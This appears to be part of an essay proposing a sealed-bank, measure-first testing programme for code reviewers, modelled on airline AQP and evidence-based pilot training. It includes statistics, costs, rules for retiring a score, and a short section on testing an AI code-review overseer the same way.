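The Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) is a voluntary alternative to the standard American rules for training airline crews. When crews return for simulator training, some of the manoeuvres they fly are "first look" items. The FAA's *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024), which contains the regulations, defines first look as an assessment "before any briefing, training, or practice on those tasks". The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), an advisory circular, explains how it works:

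1. The airline lists manoeuvres that crews tend to lose through lack of practice, and samples from the list so that every item comes up during the evaluation period.
2. The crew flies a sampled manoeuvre without a briefing. It may warm up on other manoeuvres first.
3. An instructor grades this first attempt before the crew repeats it.
4. A crew that does badly suffers no penalty, but has to train until it is proficient before the main evaluation, which is a complete simulated flight.
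5. The airline pools the grades and looks for trends.

The FAA regards first look mainly as a measure of how well crews as a group retain their skills, and leaves the assessment of individuals to later tests. Longridge, in *Overview of the Advanced Qualification Program*, adds that the grades provide a baseline for measuring what the training achieves. If a whole group repeatedly does badly, the airline may need to change the training's content or offer it more often. The FAA at first lets an airline spread the full set of skills over at most 24 months, but may extend this to 36 if the data show that crews keep their skills.

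Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) used first-look grades to study 30 airline pilots. They flew five manoeuvres, including an engine failure on take-off, on basic instruments without automatic throttles or computer guidance. Their average grades ranged from under 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for a take-off, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meets the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. Yet all 30 had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a similar sequence on basic instruments alone. Gillen did not grade them again after a briefing, so the study doesn't show how much higher they would have scored in an ordinary check. It also has no earlier grades for the same pilots, so the decline in their skills is an inference.

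Evidence-based training (EBT), which many countries allow in place of traditional checks, also begins by measuring. The *EBT Implementation Guide* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, divides each training module into three phases. The crew flies a realistic scenario in the evaluation phase, then practises difficult manoeuvres, and then flies training scenarios in a longer third phase. The instructor grades each competency, such as communication or manual flying, at the end of the evaluation phase, according to *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, guidance from the CAA, the British aviation regulator. Regulators can allow a different order of phases in some circumstances.

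The British rule, the CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, in effect assumes that skill carries over within a case family, and a company should be careful about copying that assumption. The rule sorts aircraft malfunctions by characteristics such as urgency and complexity, and treats proficiency in one malfunction as equivalent to proficiency in others with the same characteristics. Skill may often carry over in this way, but the Boeing 747 pilots who all handled a rehearsed stall correctly had trouble with an unexpected one. A company can test the assumption by giving reviewers two cases from a supposed family and checking whether those who catch the fault in one usually catch the fault in the other.

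An evaluation can also surprise pilots less if airlines reuse scenarios. IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment* (2021) found that about half of its expert group used the scenarios printed in the international manual, some of which had become dated, while the other half wrote their own. Operators with more experience of EBT were more likely to write their own. Longridge reports that writing new scenarios for AQP took so much time that airlines badly needed software to help.

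There is little evidence that these programmes make pilots better. Michael Varney, whose company Salient has 90 airline clients, reported cuts in remedial training of up to 90% under EBT, according to Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training*. Those cuts could mean that pilots improved or that instructors became more lenient. Varney also warned that programmes drift during their first two or three years. However, nearly all major American airlines had joined AQP when Longridge wrote, which shows that measuring first is workable on a large scale.

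### Eight rules

The following rules are a proposal for the software company. There is some evidence for each of them, but nobody has tested them together.

1. **Measure first, then train.** A score taken after practice mixes skill with familiarity, and student pilots who had studied published questions lost 23 points on new ones.
2. **Let cases move from the sealed bank to the practice bank, and never back.** The company should assume that a used case stays known, since radiologists passed exam questions on for at least 15 years.
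3. **Hold out whole families.** New York's teachers could coach pupils on the form of a question without knowing the next question. Pilot trainers have used a held-out event to good effect. Cadets at an airline-owned flight school recovered from an upset they had never practised 16.4% of the time before a course and 86.6% after it, according to AFM's *US airline owned FTO highlights significant benefits from implementing UPRT since 2022*. The supplier of the course has an interest in that result, but the choice of test was sound.
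4. **Give the sealed bank a custodian who neither trains reviewers nor answers for their scores.** At the Y-12 nuclear site, the contractor that took the security tests also helped to plan them, and guards saw the scenarios the day before.
5. **Debrief fully on practice cases and coarsely on sealed ones.** Exam candidates who never learnt the correct answer repeated the same mistake about two-thirds of the time, so reviewers need details. But detailed results on cases still in use can reveal the answer key.
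6. **Include audit cases.** In Kentucky, the usual statistical check looked normal while scores inflated severely.
7. **Plant a few covert cases in ordinary work.** Radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic and 12% in an announced test of the same images.
8. **Say in advance when a score will be retired.** Managers who wait for the results will find reasons to keep a flattering score.

### A year with 40 reviewers

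The company's original 50 cases go into the practice bank, because Reviewer A and others have already had two debriefings on them. For the sealed bank, writers prepare enough new families of cases to last two years. Each family starts with four cases built on the same program or template, two faulty and two sound. The custodian chooses by lottery which families to use each quarter and which ten a year to keep for covert tests during normal work. In those ten families, the writers plant faults in the two sound cases as well, which gives 40 covert faults a year.

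The lottery makes scores comparable from quarter to quarter without anchor cases. If the writers produced each quarter's cases just before the test, a drop in scores could mean that the new cases were harder. With a lottery, the quarters differ in difficulty only by chance, and the standard error accounts for that. When the company replaces the bank after two years, it can keep 25 randomly chosen families unopened and mix them into the new bank so that scores from the two banks can be compared.

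Each quarter then runs as follows:

1. On the first Monday morning, all 40 reviewers judge 20 sealed cases each, 10 of them faulty, in their usual review tool. The cases come from 25 families, five of which are audit families with unusual faults or familiar faults in an unusual form. Each reviewer gets a different selection, with no more than one case from any family, and each case goes to eight reviewers.
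2. During that week, the custodian scores the verdicts and checks the answer key for any fault that all eight reviewers missed. Managers receive the group's hit rate and false-alarm rate, with their margins of error.
3. A week after the test, the custodian hands all 25 families to the trainers, who go through them with the reviewers in full.
4. For the rest of the quarter, reviewers practise only on the practice bank, which now contains 100 more cases.
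5. At some point in the quarter, ten of the reviewers each receive one covert case in their normal work. Every reviewer gets one a year. These cases come from separate families in the same lottery, so they should be about as hard as the announced ones. The custodian makes sure that the faulty code can't reach customers.

One sitting a quarter is enough, because each one measures what reviewers have kept from the last quarter's training and serves as the baseline for the next quarter's. Like first look, it tests what they can do after three months, which matters more at work than what they can do at the end of a course. To find out whether a new course caused an improvement, the company can give it to a random half of the reviewers in one quarter and to the others in the next. The difference between the two halves' average scores would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the company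 could detect only a large effect.

### What the scores can support

Suppose the group's hit rate is 80%. The reviewers make 400 judgements of faulty cases in a quarter, so if these were independent the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points. But eight people judge each faulty case, so the judgements are clustered. If differences between cases account for a tenth of the variation, as do differences between reviewers, the standard error for these 40 people becomes

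√(0.8 × 0.2 × (0.1/50 + 0.8/400)) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. If the two faulty cases in a family are always equally hard, the company in effect has 25 cases instead of 50, and the standard error rises to 3.1 points.

| What the company wants to know | Judgements of faulty cases | Standard error if independent | Standard error allowing for shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's hit rate in one quarter | 400 | 2.0 points | 2.5 to 3.1 points |
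| Group's hit rate in one year | 1,600 | 1.0 point | 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| Change in the group's hit rate from one year to the next | 1,600 in each year | 1.4 points | 1.8 to 2.2 points |
| One reviewer's hit rate in one quarter | 10 | 12.6 points | 12.6 points |
| One reviewer's hit rate in one year | 40 | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

The last column doesn't change for individuals because all of a reviewer's cases come from different families. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the standard errors for false alarms are the same.

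One quarter's results therefore support claims only about the group. A reviewer who catches eight faults out of ten could plausibly have a long-run hit rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The company should not rank reviewers on so little data, or even show managers the individual figures.

After a year, a reviewer who has caught 32 of 40 faults has an interval of about 64% to 91% for their true hit rate. This is precise enough to identify a reviewer who is doing very badly, but the company has to allow for how many reviewers it is measuring. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 80% will catch 26 or fewer out of 40 about 2% of the time. If all 40 reviewers had that hit rate, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them scored that low in a year. A low annual score is therefore a reason to give that reviewer another 40 faulty cases and as many sound ones, but not enough reason to take them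 off the job.

The company has to record more detail than it reports. In *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP*, Johnson and Goldsmith found that when airlines used only two passing grades and one failing grade, evaluators marked virtually every performance as acceptable. They recommend using at least four grades and tracking trends in a database without names. The company's custodian can store every verdict, how long it took and how confident the reviewer was, but release only two group figures each quarter.

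### What it costs

At five hours a case, the 400 announced cases for a year would take 2,000 hours to write and check. Writing them in families takes less time. If the first case in a family takes five hours and each of the other three takes two, a family takes 11 hours. The company needs 100 families a year for the quarterly tests and ten more for the covert cases.

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
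|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking cases | 110 families × 11 hours | 1,210 |
| Taking the sealed tests | 40 reviewers × 80 cases × 5 minutes | 267 |
| Debriefing and practice | 40 reviewers × 4 quarters × 2 hours | 320 |
| Custodian | 4 quarters × 40 hours | 160 |
| Preparing, placing and tracking covert cases | 40 cases × 2 hours | 80 |
| Total | | 2,037 |

This is the work of about one and a quarter people, or 3% of the reviewers' combined working time. Because the lottery needs the whole bank, the company also has to spend 2,420 hours writing two years' worth of cases before the first test. A company that can't wait that long could begin with a one-year bank.

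Each reviewer spends about 15 hours a year on tests and practice. Airline pilots spend about as long in the simulator under EBT, for which IATA suggests 48 hours over three years. The estimate of five minutes a case assumes short extracts. If the company used only full code changes that take 20 minutes each, the tests alone would take 1,067 hours, so it may prefer to include only a few full changes.

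### When to retire a score

The company writes down the following rules before the first test. The custodian applies them, because trainers and managers have more to lose from a disappointing result.

| What happens | What the company stops claiming | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| The group catches 90% or more of the faults for two quarters in a row | That the test can tell good reviewers from very good ones | Prepares a harder bank and uses both banks for one quarter |
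| Over a year, the hit rate rises at least 10 points more on ordinary cases than on audit cases | That reviewers have improved generally | Reports the audit gain beside the ordinary one and broadens the course |
| Reviewers catch 26 or fewer of the year's 40 covert faults while catching about 80% in announced tests | That the announced score describes everyday work | Looks into workload, tools and the effect of rare faults |
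| A trainer or reviewer sees a sealed family before the test | Anything based on that family | Moves the family to the practice bank, and discards the quarter's score if this affects more than three of the 25 families |
| More than a third of the faults found in recent work are of kinds missing from the bank | That the score describes the present job | Writes a new bank |

The 90% figure follows the advice to airports on replacing their easiest threat images. The 10-point rule is based on the standard error of the difference between the two gains, which is 4.5 to 5.5 points with this many cases. The programme would therefore probably detect inflation of 17 points, as in the earlier example, but could easily miss inflation of 5 points. For 26 hits in 40 covert cases, the exact 95% interval is 48% to 79%, so its upper end is just below the announced 80%. The limits of three families and one-third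 are guesses, and a company could reasonably choose others if it does so beforehand.

Retiring a score doesn't mean the reviewers have done anything wrong. In the third row, for instance, they may be just as skilled as the announced test suggests but have too little time at work. The company can keep using the announced score to compare one year with the next, as long as it stops presenting 80% as the share of faults its reviewers catch.

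AQP has a comparable safeguard for everyday work. Airlines may replace their scheduled in-flight checks of captains with unannounced ones, as long as they check every captain at least once every 24 months and do at least half as many checks each year as they have captains. Captains can't prepare specially for an unannounced check, but they can still make a special effort once they see the evaluator on board. A covert code review case also prevents that special effort, because reviewers don't know they are being tested.

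### Changes for an AI overseer

An AI overseer can take the same quarterly test after the reviewers have finished and before the custodian releases the families to the trainers. It judges all 100 cases, so nobody has to write extra ones. With 50 faulty cases each quarter, its hit rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points for one quarter and 3 for a full year.

Testing people and the AI overseer on the same cases also shows whether they miss the same faults. If each misses 20% and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If they find the same faults difficult, as many as 20% could get past both, and the second check would add very little. Testing them on different cases can't show which is true.

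Trainers use practice cases to choose among versions of the overseer. The custodian runs only the final version on the sealed cases, along with an untrained counterpart to show what the training achieved. Because each quarter uses new families of cases, trainers can respond freely to the last result without using up a feedback budget. If they want sealed results more than once a quarter, the company has to buy more families or limit what it tells them.

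Because the overseer's logs and explanations may quote the cases, the custodian also keeps those records until the families move to the practice bank. Using each family only once also limits the damage if an outside supplier runs the overseer and keeps the cases.

A human reviewer changes slowly, but an AI overseer can change overnight when a supplier updates the model or someone edits its instructions. The company should record which version each score belongs to and treat a changed overseer as untested. To retest it sooner, the company can run the next quarter's AI test early, since the human reviewers will not see those cases until their own test. For covert cases, it can replay past work with faults added.

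### Changes for a small organisation

A firm with four reviewers can give all of them the same 20 cases each quarter, using five complete families of four cases, and debrief them after each test. This takes 20 families a year, or 220 hours of writing. Each reviewer would see several cases from the same family in one test. Spreading each family's cases across the four quarters would take the same amount of writing, but it would be worse because reviewers would meet the same families repeatedly and the firm could not debrief them until the end of the year. With five complete families a quarter, the group's annual hit rate would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the firm would have only 40 faulty cases a year for judging each reviewer.

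Ten such firms could instead run the 40-reviewer programme together. Each would spend 110 hours a year writing ten of the 100 families for the announced tests, and its own reviewers would get cases only from the other 90. One of the firms or a paid outsider could act as custodian. The firms would have to write similar kinds of software and trust one another not to leak the cases. Smaller airlines faced a similar problem with AQP. Johnson and Goldsmith report that the necessary databases were too expensive for many of them, and that the FAA paid for a model version that any airline could use for free.

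If a firm can adopt only one of the eight rules, it should choose the first. In any practice session, reviewers can write down their verdicts before anyone discusses the case. This takes a few minutes and needs no extra cases. After a year, the firm has a record of how its reviewers did on material they had not seen before.

### Does withholding lessons cost safety?

A drawback of the programme is that reviewers must wait a week after each test for their debriefing. In that week, 40 reviewers who each judge 20 pieces of code a day get through 4,000 pieces. If 1% are faulty and the debriefing would have raised the share of faults they catch by 8 percentage points, they miss about three more faults because of the delay.

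The objection is right when one of those three could kill somebody. If the test shows that most reviewers miss a dangerous and common fault, the company should warn them the same day and stop using that family for measurement. The custodian needs the authority to do this without asking permission. Similarly, AQP requires crews who fail a first-look manoeuvre to train on it before their main evaluation.

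The objection is weaker for the families that stay sealed for a year or two, because nobody has missed a fault in those cases yet and so there is no particular lesson to withhold. If trainers think reviewers need practice on that kind of fault, they can write a practice family for it at any time.

### Are sealed cases too expensive?

The company can use all the sealed cases for practice a week later, so much of the work of writing them also serves training. If it would have written 100 practice families a year anyway, keeping training and measurement apart adds only the custodian's 160 hours and 190 hours for the covert cases. But reviewers could probably practise well with fewer new cases. If 25 new families a year were enough, the 825 hours spent on the other 75 would be mainly for measurement.

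That is too much if the company would run the same course whatever the score. But a two-day course for 40 reviewers takes 640 hours of their time, so a company that runs several courses a year, and would change them based on the results, has good reason to find out whether they work.

The objection also holds for precise scores for individuals. To reduce one reviewer's standard error to 3 points, the company would need to test that person on about 178 faulty cases a year, more than four times as many as the programme provides. With an equal number of sound cases, the reviewer would spend 30 hours a year on tests. Few employers would pay for that much testing for every reviewer, though it might be reasonable for someone who approves safety-critical releases on their own.

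### Could one large test serve both purposes?

For some material, the same tests could be used for both training and measurement. For example, reviewers who memorise a complete list of industry conventions have learnt what they need. A single session can also serve both purposes if the measurement comes first, as it does in EBT. A very large bank of tests protects against memorisation because it makes individual cases hard to remember.

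A large bank of cases doesn't protect against coaching if the cases resemble one another. The FAA's 915 published questions did not prevent coaching, and 1.2 million projected images could not show whether the European airport's screeners had really improved. Extra cases from the same families add little information. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, then 10,000 cases from 25 families measure a reviewer's skill about as precisely as 124 unrelated cases. Reviewers who had trained on those cases would also already know all 25 families.
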